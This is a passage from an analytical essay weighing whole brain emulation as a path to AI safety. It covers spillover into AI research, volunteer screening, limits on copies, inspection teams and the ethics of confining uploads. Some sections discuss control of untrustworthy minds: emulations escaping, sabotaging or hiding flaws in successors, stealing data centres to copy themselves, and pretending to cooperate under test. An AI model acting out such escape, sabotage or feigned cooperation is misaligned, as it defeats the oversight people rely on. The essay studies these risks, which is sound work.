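A third hope is that uploads would change the world more slowly than AI, which would give people time to correct mistakes. Uploads need more computing than an efficient AI would, so there might be few of them at first. Their advantages over biological people would also be mainly in speed and numbers, not in quality of thought. Bostrom isn't convinced that these limits would slow the change much. A slower change would also let several rival groups acquire uploads, and he doubts that would be an improvement.

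*Superintelligence 27*, a guide to this part of the book, suggests that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. For example, an emulation with no working memory might be useless as an employee, while the next version could do almost any office job.

Bostrom's best-known objection is that a world with uploads would still face the later arrival of more powerful AI, which he calls the second transition. If AI came first, it would make uploads obsolete for most purposes, so humanity would face only one dangerous transition. Uploads wouldn't make AI obsolete, so if they came first, somebody would still build AI and humanity would have to survive both transitions. He expects uploads to make the second transition safer, but finds it very unclear whether they would make it safe enough to justify the first.

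A push for uploads might also fail to produce them. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. He considers neuromorphic AI less safe, on average, than AI designed from scratch. Developers can copy a useful mechanism from the brain without understanding it, and the resulting system wouldn't have human motives unless someone managed to add them.

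He concludes that promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who is very pessimistic about making AI safe and isn't too worried about spillover, rival groups or the second transition. That person would also expect uploads and AI to arrive at about the same time, and want superintelligence neither very early nor very late. In 2014 he thought uploads were at least 15 or 20 years away, so speeding them up would matter mainly if AI came late. Current forecasts put AI decades ahead of uploads, so the condition that they arrive at about the same time is the hardest to meet.

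Bostrom reaches a different answer for people who care mostly about those already alive. Nearly everyone alive today will die within a century unless technology prevents it, so it might be reasonable, on this view, to accept a greater risk to humanity for a better chance that they are uploaded or live much longer. This may explain some of the enthusiasm for emulation, but it isn't evidence that emulation makes AI safer.

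### Using uploads to build safe AI

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman accept that uploads would be only a transitional stage. If human researchers can design advanced AI, uploaded researchers can do it faster, so a world with uploads would end up with either AI or a permanent halt to AI research. Salamon, who gave the talk, thought uploads would probably improve the chances of a good outcome.

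Her main reason is that uploads could turn a short lead into a long one. She says the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If a project with a four-year lead ran uploads at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before a rival caught up. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed provides 50,000 subjective years.

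Salamon adds that uploads would get faster as computers did. Faster chips would make an experimental AI harder for a biological researcher to follow, but not for an upload running on the same chips. Planners could also prepare laws and tests for uploads in advance, because they know roughly what human minds are like.

davidad's uploading plan had a similar aim, which was to run alignment researchers faster than biological ones. Eth goes further and judges uploading mainly by its effect on the second transition, which he expects to be much more dangerous than the first. He draws on Hanson's prediction that most uploads would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people, and also better at obeying laws and preparing for disasters. A well-coordinated group of uploads from many cultures might even come close to working out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought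 faster. If a team like that couldn't make AI safe, Eth argues, biological people would be even less likely to succeed.

That comparison is fair if the uploads are faithful and every dangerous AI project waits for them. But uploads could speed up the dangerous projects too. Eth notes that the economy Hanson describes would be far more competitive than today's, so companies might treat safety work as a luxury. Making safety research a thousand times faster does little good if a rival's uploads are making AI more powerful just as quickly. The lead in Salamon's example provides protection only while nobody else has uploads.

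The lead would also be worth much less on present-day hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a likely maximum of about five times human speed. At that speed, a six-month lead would give an upload two and a half years of subjective time, which could still be useful but is far less than 50,000 years.

The uploads would also have to stay accurate long enough to do research. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* suggested using emulations that behave like a person only for a limited time. Each copy would solve a small piece of a problem, write notes for the next copy, and stop before its errors grew.

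The essay expresses strong doubt that copies lasting two minutes could solve a hard problem this way, and doubt that even 30 minutes would be enough. Copies lasting five or ten hours might plausibly do so, but perhaps hundreds or thousands of times less efficiently than biological researchers. A month would probably be enough, especially if biological people directed the work.

Each copy would spend much of its time catching up. If a copy lasts ten hours and spends eight reading notes, it has only two left for new work. The project could save a copy that had just finished reading and restart from there, much as Shulman's superorganisms do, but the notes would keep growing.

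To show what is lost when short-lived copies hand over their work, the author imagines a scientist who took six months to make a discovery. Halfway through, the scientist could have written the best possible notes and handed the problem to colleagues. If the colleagues would have needed four and a half months to finish, instead of the scientist's three, the handover would have added six weeks. A team of short-lived copies would face a delay of this kind at every restart.

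### How unfinished uploads could help AI developers

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* accepts that a real human upload would be very helpful, and that the risk of running one would probably be worth taking. Its objection is to the research that has to come first:

1. An upload requires many separate achievements, such as mapping the wiring, modelling each kind of cell and working out how neurons learn. Scientists will make progress on the easier ones first.
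2. A finished upload would have abilities that AI lacked, or there would be little point in making it. Some of those abilities would appear in partial brain emulations before the whole project succeeded.
3. AI developers don't need a whole person. They can take a useful part, combine it with ordinary machine learning and train the result to be as capable as possible.
4. AI would therefore become more dangerous before any upload was ready to help.

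The essay estimates that upload research is harmful if it solves between 5% and 95% of the problems. A project that relies on machine learning to fill gaps in its emulation would make matters worse by showing AI developers how to do the same.

Another reader thought that starting with flies, mice and small primates would make emulation safer, since an emulated mouse was very unlikely to become a superintelligence. The author replied that someone else could take the mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex and train it. The method for making an emulated mouse could therefore help someone build a harmful, nonhuman system, even though the mouse itself might be harmless.

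A single secret project might prevent this, but the author doubts that it could reach a human upload without leaks. Staff change jobs, and just learning that a method works helps outsiders reproduce it. Even a project that tried to copy the brain without understanding it would develop tools that could copy a small piece of cortex.

The essay allows several exceptions. Emulation research might do more good than harm if:

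- there is a fairly direct route to a working upload, with few useful partial results on the way
- an emulation that can't learn turns out to be both easy to make and useful
- AI developers find partial brain emulations harder to exploit than the author expects
- another group has already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms, so that emulation research can't reveal much more
- the research only maps the brain's wiring and doesn't try to work out how the brain learns

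The author, who isn't a neuroscientist, says that the essay's views are mostly recent and that little effort went into looking for an emulation plan that would avoid the problem.

Koene and Sandberg were more hopeful at a 2019 workshop run by the Carboncopies Foundation, which Koene founded to promote emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that they thought emulation research wouldn't necessarily reveal much that would help AI. Wiley explains that a project might need to know how individual neurons work, but not how billions of them produce intelligence. He adds that "at best, it is unclear" whether emulation will play a significant role in AI research.

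The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can copy a brain without understanding it. If Koene and Sandberg are right that this is possible, spillover into AI will be small and uploads will be relatively easy to make. If Byrnes is right that scientists can't repair a faulty emulation until they know what its circuits are for, AI developers will have that knowledge before anyone has a working upload. Spillover is therefore likely to be worst when uploading is least likely to succeed.

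At the same workshop, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations that study catastrophic risks, worried about uploads that were highly capable but not quite human. A project might find that removing some human trait gave its uploads an advantage. The uploaders themselves would then have a reason to stop short of a faithful copy, even if nobody stole a partial emulation. Tallinn also doubted that uploads could keep up with AI, and compared the idea to helping horses compete with cars.

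### Choosing which brain research to speed up

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make uploads come first. She listed computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the main things uploading needs, and pointed out that progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI. A funder would have to find research that helped uploads, or AI safety, much more than it helped AI developers.

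Eth's candidate is the nanoscale neural probe, which doesn't yet exist. Many of these probes together could record chemical and electrical activity inside living brain cells. Eth thinks uploading is unlikely without them because scans of dead tissue can't show this activity, but that developers of neuromorphic AI could fill gaps in their knowledge with their own algorithms.

He admits that the probes would speed up neuromorphic AI too, but expects them to speed up uploading more. Suppose neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive in 2060 and uploads in 2062. If the probes brought uploads forward by five years and neuromorphic AI by two, uploads would arrive in 2057, a year before neuromorphic AI.

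De novo AI is so far ahead that winning that race would matter only if something held de novo AI back. The probes would also record how living synapses change as an animal learns, which may be what AI developers most want to know.

Byrnes generally agrees that research aimed at uploading is likely to do harm, although he holds that view weakly and would want to know the details of each project. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, because of how he thinks the brain divides its work.

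In his view, the cortex runs a large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, and understanding it could help someone build dangerous AI. The hypothalamus and brainstem, much deeper in the brain, contain the circuits behind innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. Mapping the cortex would mostly reveal what one brain had learned rather than the algorithm it learned with, much as a trained AI model's settings don't reveal the method that trained it. Scientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he expects a complete map to add little that AI developers can use.

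Scientists could learn much more from maps of the deeper regions. Byrnes says these regions contain a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions, and estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten of them a year. At that rate they would need several centuries to finish. A map would help researchers decide which groups to study first, though it wouldn't show which ones produce compassion.

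If the research succeeded, AI developers might learn how to give a system drives that lead it to care about people. Byrnes argues that companies can build powerful AI without solving this problem, so nobody can count on them to solve it. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They say that existing brain maps leave out the structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that training AI on people's approval or disapproval seems to change its behaviour without changing its hidden goals.

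The same maps would make uploads safer. An emulation with an accurate cortex and faulty drives could be as clever as the original person but lack whatever made that person kind. Byrnes therefore wants scientists to understand the drives well before they understand the learning algorithm, but he says most neuroscientists who are good at algorithms work on the cortex.

In reply to Byrnes, the essay's author said that its main argument doesn't cover projects that only map wiring. But the author thinks publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier, and distrusts the idea of accepting slightly faster AI in return for much better safety. The author's reasons are that many people have justified AI research that way, with bad results, and that funders couldn't tell the good projects from the harmful ones. Byrnes thinks the lesson is to examine such claims sceptically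 and demand a large benefit, but not to reject them all in advance.

Byrnes makes the stronger case about the deep brain, because he explains why mapping it would help safety more than it would help AI developers. A cautious project could reduce the remaining risk by mapping the deep brain first and most of the cortex later.

Timing is a bigger problem for him. He hopes for a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, and researchers would then need years to interpret it. That will be too late if AI overtakes people within the next few years. Byrnes thinks there is a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that AI will take more than 20 years to do so.

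### Flourish and the brain's "core algorithm"

At least one company would be eager to use the findings of emulation research. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April 2026 that Thomas Reardon, who had led work on a wristband for controlling Meta's devices, was raising money for a company called Flourish. By June it had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money.

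Flourish wants to find the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build AI, not to upload anyone. The AI would keep learning after its initial training and run on 50 watts or less. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* quotes at length from a Wired article that describes neuroscientists running their own laboratory experiments alongside AI researchers. The founders hadn't yet worked out how to build this AI and planned to sell more conventional models in the meantime.

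The sum is roughly five to 25 times what emulation research receives in a year, so Flourish may discover more about the brain's algorithms than any upload project could leak to it. That would meet one of the essay's exceptions, since a crash programme to build uploads would then reveal little new. But if Flourish gets stuck, a well-funded emulation project might supply the insight it needs. According to the essay, Flourish would eagerly adopt any cheaper or more accurate way to study how the brain works.

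If Flourish succeeded, governments might find AI much harder to control. Officials can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but they would struggle to find a powerful AI that used only 50 watts. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, enough to run 14 such systems. Investors take the idea seriously, but Flourish has not yet shown that it works.

### Whether spillover still matters

AI has become extremely capable while borrowing little from the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) quotes the historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the simplified account of neurons that inspired early artificial networks "complete rubbish". Lately AI has helped brain research more than the reverse. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who both map brains, expect AI to drive much of the future progress in brain mapping.

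One of the essay's readers considered spillover mostly irrelevant because AI companies were making rapid progress without neuroscience. Either governments would ban AI research or the companies would build superintelligence anyway. The author replied that spillover would matter under a ban, because officials can monitor big training runs much more easily than ideas, and upload research could keep producing new ideas for AI while everyone else had stopped. The author also pointed out that the case for uploads depends on human brains still being able to do something important that AI can't. If they can, a project would have to reproduce that ability in a computer before it had an upload.

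Upload research would also be most useful during a pause in AI development, because uploads would otherwise arrive too late to affect the outcome. Its benefit and harm therefore depend on much the same circumstances, and a government that paused AI would have to decide whether emulation research counted as AI research.

Without a pause, both effects look tiny. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would bring that AI forward by only about a day. It then multiplies four guesses to estimate the benefit:

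- a 10% chance that uploads would be useful for safety at all
- a 10% chance that governments would then manage to pause AI
- a 0.3% chance that the early spending would get uploads finished before the pause collapsed
- a fall of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if it did

The result is a reduction in risk of about three in a million. If an extra year of preparation for AI would reduce the risk by one percentage point, losing a day would increase it by about 27 in a million, nine times the benefit. The harm and benefit would be equal if a year of preparation reduced the risk by only about 0.11 percentage points. All these inputs are uncertain, but the comparison shows that even a very small spillover can outweigh the benefit.

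### Comparing the paths with numbers

A simple calculation can combine Bostrom's second transition with the danger of an unfinished programme. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.30 if AI comes first. If uploads come first, they carry a risk of 0.10, and AI built afterwards carries a risk of 0.15. Humanity faces the second risk only if it survives the first, so the total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.235.

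In this example, uploads first is clearly better, and would remain so as long as uploads cut the risk of the later AI transition from 0.30 to below about 0.22. If the uploads themselves carried a risk of 0.20, the total risk would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32, and AI first would be slightly better.

But a funder can't guarantee that uploads will come first. Suppose the programme has a one in ten chance of producing uploads before advanced AI, and that if it fails, its partial results raise AI risk to 0.32. The total risk is then 0.1 × 0.235 + 0.9 × 0.32, or about 0.31, which is worse than not starting the programme.

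The table shows the total risk for different chances of success. The risk without any programme is 0.300.

| Chance that uploads come first | Total if failure raises AI risk to 0.32 | Total if failure raises AI risk to 0.305 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.319 | 0.304 |
| 10% | 0.312 | 0.298 |
| 25% | 0.299 | 0.288 |
| 50% | 0.278 | 0.270 |

With the larger spillover, the programme needs about a 24% chance of success to break even. Even if better uploads removed all the risk from later AI, leaving only their own risk of 0.10, the programme would still need about a 9% chance.

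Unless spillover is close to zero, the chance of success therefore determines whether the programme is worth pursuing. Eth and Salamon mostly discuss what would happen if uploads came first, and they could be right about all of it even if the programme is not worth pursuing. On current forecasts, and without a long pause in AI development, even a 1% chance of success may be an overestimate. At 1%, the programme would be worthwhile only if failure raised the risk from AI by less than about 0.07 percentage points.

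Byrnes's proposal does better because it can be useful without producing an upload. If developers learned enough from maps of the deep brain to lower AI risk from 0.30 to 0.29, the research would be worthwhile even if nobody ever ran an emulation.

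## Choosing whom to upload and under what limits

Any programme that ran an upload would have to decide whose brain to scan and how much power to give the upload. Careful selection costs little compared with a scan, and it is the only safeguard that would still help if all the others failed. But it relies on predicting how someone will behave in a situation nobody has faced.

### Screening the volunteers

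Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose a selection process based partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts:

1. Advertise worldwide, and ask each applicant for basic health information and a short essay on why they want to be uploaded.
2. Test the remaining applicants' personality, values and intelligence, making the tests tedious enough to put off anyone who isn't serious.
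3. Bring a small group to live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project can afford.

One proposal is to upload compassionate people aged 21 to 65 who are happy with their lives and not very interested in power. It would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence. It would also exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

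Feygin and colleagues give no figures for how well this would work, but employers and courts have used similar methods for decades. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed research on hiring and found that structured interviews were the best predictor of job performance, with a correlation of about 0.42. Integrity tests, which are meant to identify dishonest applicants, had a correlation of 0.31.

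Integrity tests seem weaker at predicting actual misconduct. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that test scores had a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that employees reported themselves, but only 0.15 with misconduct reported by other people or company records. Courts and hospitals use other instruments to predict violence. Seena Fazel and colleagues combined results for nearly 25,000 people and found that 41% of those rated moderate or high risk went on to commit violence. Of those rated low risk, 91% did not.

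Even a weak test can be useful when there are many applicants, though it is much better at keeping out terrible candidates than at finding an exceptionally good one. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the project picks the highest scorer, and the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true trustworthiness. If both follow a bell curve, the person chosen has about a 15% chance of being less trustworthy than the average applicant, but only about a 0.03% chance of being among the worst 1%. With a correlation of 0.15, these chances rise to 31% and 0.2%.

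Those figures come from people constrained by bosses, colleagues and police. Nobody has checked a test against how people behave with unlimited power, and the honesty questionnaire in the Swiss leadership experiment did not predict who would resist the temptations of power. Applicants who hope to live forever also have a strong reason to fake their answers. Researchers could make faking harder by living with applicants for months, but the applicants would know they were being watched. Astronauts go through unusually thorough screening, but in 2007 Lisa Nowak, who had flown on the space shuttle seven months earlier, attacked a romantic rival with pepper spray.

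### Who would really go first

The people best suited to being uploaded may not volunteer. The first scans will probably destroy the brain, so volunteers are likely to be dying, unusually willing to take risks, or very eager for immortality or influence. Feygin and colleagues warn that researchers might be able to read an upload's memories, which would leave the volunteer and everyone they had ever known with no privacy. They suggest asking close relatives for consent as well. A considerate person might refuse to volunteer to protect other people's privacy.

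One way around the problem is to choose among people who agreed to have their brains preserved after death. The project could then judge each candidate by their whole life, which is better evidence than a few months of observation. But it would still need to have tested them while they were alive, and many would have died with damaged brains or well past the proposed age limit.

Whoever pays for the project may have other priorities. A billionaire who has spent $100 billion on microscopes may expect to be uploaded first. A government might prefer a loyal officer to a more ethical person who thinks independently, and a company would want the upload who earned the most per chip. The funder could replace any ethicist on the selection committee who objected.

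Competition could also lead a project to run its uploads before it knew whether to trust them. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warns that early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had altered to work better. A business or state that waited for more reliable ones could lose an enormous advantage. He suggests using the unreliable emulations to make better ones, under human supervision to prevent escape or sabotage.

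Supervision would slow the emulations down. Suppose emulations running at 100 times human speed could do 100 days of work in one day, but people needed five days to check it. The job would then take six days instead of 100, so a project with no close rival might accept the delay. Supervision fails if the emulations can hide a flaw in their successors that the supervisors don't understand.

### One good person or many

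Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers together, so that any one upload could cause less trouble if it went wrong. They also want volunteers from several cultures, so that more people would accept the uploads. With several volunteers, none would have to go through the process alone.

Suppose each candidate has an independent 5% chance of abusing great power. Among 20 uploads, the chance that at least one would abuse it is 64%, but the chance that most would is less than one in a billion. Uploading 20 people is therefore much safer than uploading one if the majority can restrain a dangerous minority, but much more dangerous if one upload can defeat all the others.

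In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist, gave two reasons to worry about the balance of power between uploads. Groups that fear each other have an incentive to attack first. A small lead could also grow quickly, because an upload can turn money directly into copies that share its aims. A billionaire who is a bad manager may gain little from 1,000 times more money, but an upload could use that money to get 1,000 times more work done.

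The one-in-a-billion figure also depends on the assumption that the 20 uploads would go wrong independently. A mistake in a learning rule could make all of them callous, whichever countries they came from. Separate teams using different methods would protect against this better than a diverse group of volunteers, but would cost more.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since the world would then start with more emulations, though they regard this as one of their weaker predictions. A larger population would make it harder for one person to dominate, provided that the uploads had similar amounts of hardware. The plan to use an upload as a guardian, however, needs that upload to be able to dominate the others.

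### Limits on speed, copying and votes

A speed limit would stop an upload from getting too far ahead of the people supervising it, and a limit on copies would stop it from copying itself into an army. Inspectors could enforce both fairly easily as long as each upload needed thousands of chips. But uploads would lose most of the advantages that were supposed to help them keep pace with AI, and any country that ignored the limits would gain an advantage over those that observed them.

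Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This hardware limit on speed weakens as processors improve. A legal limit might need a minimum speed as well as a maximum. A Gizmodo article about Sandberg's views on emulations' rights raises the question of whether an upload could have a right to run in real time. If its owner ran it at a hundredth of human speed, it would experience less than four days for every year that its children aged.

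Elections would need new rules too, since anyone rich enough could create a majority out of copies. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes one vote per biological person, shared among all of that person's copies and the original, if still alive. He thinks uploads must have votes and rights because they would resent being second-class citizens as much as anyone else. In a discussion below the essay, he adds that an advanced society can't risk having even a few furious people with the skills to sabotage it.

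*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Shulman and Bostrom, suggests judging whether such a rule is fair by asking whether people would accept it for themselves. If people could duplicate themselves at will, they would probably change the constitution to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones. If they could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes, they would probably require permits, or a deposit large enough to support each child.

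Sharing one vote among a person's copies would stop people from copying themselves to win elections. But a copy that had spent 30 years in its own job, with its own friends, might still have only a thousandth of a vote. An emulation built from thousands of people's scans has no single original whose vote it could share. Copies could also still influence politics by writing, lobbying and donating money.

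Readers in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion of democracy among uploads, considered several alternatives:

- New copies could wait some years before voting, as children do, so that they had time to become different people. But uploads might be designed not to change, or might choose not to.
- Anyone who made an illegal copy could lose their own rights and property to it. One reader objected that the original and the copy might not care which of them had the rights, and that an upload with 100 illegal clones might leave each with too little to live on.
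- An upload running ten times faster could have ten votes, since it would live through ten times as much of each government's term. If uploads could buy speed, this would give more votes to the rich.

Dearnaley would also divide human rights and moral worth among the copies, which is much harder to defend. If someone tortures 1,000 copies of a person, there are 1,000 victims. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. A government could reasonably limit the copies' votes and still give each copy full protection from cruelty.

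### An AI police force

Dearnaley doubts that limits on copying and voting would be enough once uploads began to enhance themselves. He expects the smartest to exploit the rest if their IQs differ by more than a factor of two or three. The only practical remedy he can see is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. It would catch, convict and contain uploads that broke the law. An upload that wanted extra abilities might have to give up its mental privacy, accept close supervision, or let someone edit it to care more about other people.

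This reverses the usual argument for uploading, because people would have to align a superhuman AI before they could safely enhance an upload. Uploads could no longer serve as the emergency solution to AI alignment. Uploading might still be worthwhile as a way to live longer, but the AI would already be the guardian. Any mistake in aligning the AI would affect every court and police force that relied on it.

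Dearnaley is probably right about uploads far more intelligent than anyone else. But the factor of two is a guess. Police often catch criminals cleverer than themselves, because the police have more people and more time and can block escape routes. A few unenhanced uploads, running at modest speed on someone else's computers, might not need a superhuman police force. Ordinary software could measure their chip use and stop them if they exceeded a limit.

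One of Dearnaley's readers suggested that if AI alignment stalls, neuroscientists could instead experiment on an emulation until it was much better aligned than an unfamiliar artificial network, because they already know a good deal about brains and would have full access to the emulation. The reader admitted that enslaving and experimenting on a human mind was dystopian, but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. However, the edited upload would no longer be the person whose good character had justified choosing them.

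### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Rival groups of uploads might agree to limit dangerous research, but each would want proof that the others were complying. Inspectors with access to everything could provide that proof, but they could also learn military secrets. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

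Shulman proposes that each group contribute trusted copies to joint inspection teams:

1. The team runs inside a program whose code is public and which protects its members from tampering.
2. All the members see the same evidence, and each has an independent way to warn the outside world of a violation.
3. The team can send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to smuggle out secrets in code.
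4. The groups regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they forget everything else they saw.

A country could then let its rivals inspect a missile factory without showing them how to attack it. Groups close to war could use such inspections to police a ban on dangerous technology. The teams would have to search almost everywhere, though, because they could otherwise miss a computer that nobody had told them about. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that encryption might make some activities easier to hide.

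The groups could instead build a new mind to enforce the treaty, which Bostrom and Shulman call a "treaty bot". If they build it together, the less skilled group may miss a flaw that the other has hidden in it. The less skilled group could build it alone and let the other inspect it, but might not be able to build one good enough. Shulman's teams partly avoid this problem, because each group can send copies that it already trusts. But a rival that stole one of those copies could learn how to deceive the rest by experimenting on it privately.

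### When a thief can steal a person

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger from emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but it is more likely to destabilise international politics if processing time is easy to steal. An upload that broke into a data centre could fill it with copies of itself, which could then help break into the next data centre.

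Their advice on openness also depends on whether computers are secure. If they are, publishing the technology makes emulation safer, presumably because no single group can monopolise it. If deep insecurity is unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because attackers could use the published methods to run copies on stolen machines. They tentatively expected security to be good enough, so they favoured open research and free software.

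Bostrom and Shulman compare pirating a digital mind to kidnapping and human trafficking. A thief could question a stolen copy, restart it whenever it refused to cooperate, and try again with a better lie. The copy would know the original person's secrets, and that person might never learn that the copy existed.

The chance to steal hardware could also make war more tempting. An attacker could delete a country's uploads, replace them with its own, and use the hardware immediately, whereas an army that massacres a human population destroys much of what it hoped to gain.

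At first, an upload's size would make it somewhat harder to steal. The model that tracks individual firing neurons takes about 8,000 terabytes. A thief would need 74 days to copy it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, compared with less than half an hour for a two-terabyte AI model. A project that limited outgoing traffic could make the theft take years. But the upload would fit on fewer than 300 large hard drives, which a dishonest employee could load into a van. The thief would still need thousands of chips to run it.

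AI companies now face a similar problem with their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* warned that adequate security might require much more investment than companies were on course to make. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five levels of security, of which the third protects against organised criminals and insiders, and the fifth against a determined attack by the most capable governments.

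Lisa Thiergart, who took part in the dialogue about davidad's uploading plan, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading AI companies were between security levels two and three and that a few might have begun on level four. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first revision of the requirements for level five. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level and warns that AI will increasingly help less well-funded attackers too.

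Governments can also lose valuable software. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, and within weeks criminals used one of them to disable computers in British hospitals. If an intelligence agency can't protect its own hacking tools, an uploading company probably can't protect an uploaded person from theft by a determined state. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition for openness therefore doesn't seem to be met yet.

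Secrecy has limits too. RAND points out in a later report that ideas are harder to protect than model weights, because they exist in conversations, documents and people's heads as well as in code. A project will probably lose control of its methods before it loses a scan. It could publish the software that protects uploads so that outsiders can look for flaws, and keep every scan under the strictest security available. That would help prevent kidnapping, but it wouldn't stop a rival from scanning somebody else.

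### Protecting others without wronging the upload

Many of these safeguards would be crimes if used on a biological person. Bradley and Saad argue that making an AI system safe can conflict with treating it ethically, and they use the example of Emma, an emulation, to identify ten ways her makers might wrong her. The conflict is especially serious for a faithful upload, which would have a human being's fears, memories and wish to be free.

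| Safety measure | Risk it reduces | Possible wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staging a false escape | The upload behaves well only when watched | Deception |
| Editing values that fail a test | The upload wants to harm people | Brainwashing |
| Reading its thoughts | It plots in secret | Surveillance |
| Sealing it in a virtual world | It escapes | Imprisonment without a crime |
| Limiting what it can learn | It becomes too powerful | Stunting |
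| Deleting copies that fail | A dangerous copy survives | Killing |

Uncertainty about whether Emma is conscious doesn't remove the problem. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to estimate at least a 50% chance that she is conscious and has moral interests. Her makers would have to justify what they did even if there were only a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a person's. Bradley and Saad note that airlines aren't allowed to expose passengers to risks nearly that high.

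The project could be defended as protecting humanity. Bradley and Saad reply that Emma's makers created the danger themselves, and they compare deleting her to assassinating innocent scientists because of what their skills might allow them to do. A comparison with quarantine supports the defence better, because governments sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong but could infect others. Quarantine can be just when it is short, necessary and as comfortable as possible, but it can also go badly wrong, as when New York confined Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without being ill, for about 26 years in total.

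A company might also argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat uploads worse if it developed them first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they each fear. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument but doesn't refute it, because refusing to test an upload might protect nobody if a ruthless rival were a month behind.

Another reply is that the project could make up for the harm by giving the upload a long and happy life. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most shoppers choose cheap meat over meat from animals that have lived well. They also point out that a later kindness doesn't undo a wrong, and that a happy final version can't compensate the earlier copies that suffered or died.

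The strongest reply is that a volunteer can consent before being uploaded. Emma couldn't agree to the process that made her, because she didn't exist yet, but an upload of a volunteer would remember agreeing. The original could approve a list of tests in advance, including some that involved deception, much as patients in a drug trial accept that they may receive a placebo. Dutch law lets some psychiatric patients agree in advance to treatment that they might refuse when they become ill.

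Advance consent has limits, though. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an upload would be bound by a contract it had no part in signing. If the upload is the same person as its original, it did sign, but if it is someone new, the original has agreed to somebody else's imprisonment. Volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw, but a project that confines an upload because it may be dangerous can't simply let it leave. If the project makes 1,000 copies, any of them might withdraw its consent.

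A project could also edit the upload until it agreed to everything, but its agreement would then mean very little. Bradley and Saad add that unusually strong evidence of consent is needed when a person accepts a serious harm for someone else's benefit, such as by donating a kidney to a stranger. Bostrom and Shulman worry that one unusually compliant person could sincerely agree to terrible conditions and then fill the world with copies who agreed to them too.

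A project could avoid some of the harm by doing most of its screening before the scan, when applicants can still walk away. It could also limit the chips an upload runs on instead of editing its mind, and pause copies that fail a test instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early minds so that society can compensate them once it no longer needs such strict safety measures. Bradley and Saad doubt that anyone can guarantee the safety of backups forever. A paused upload would also depend on people who might run out of money or forget why they had promised to wake it.

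Decent treatment would also make some uploads safer. An upload who wakes up in a sealed room, discovers that their friends are actors and learns that their captors have deleted 50 earlier copies has good reason to want to escape. A project that told the person before the upload what to expect, kept its promises and let an independent advocate visit would give the upload less reason to fight. But it would have to give up some surprise tests that might reveal whether the upload was only pretending to cooperate.
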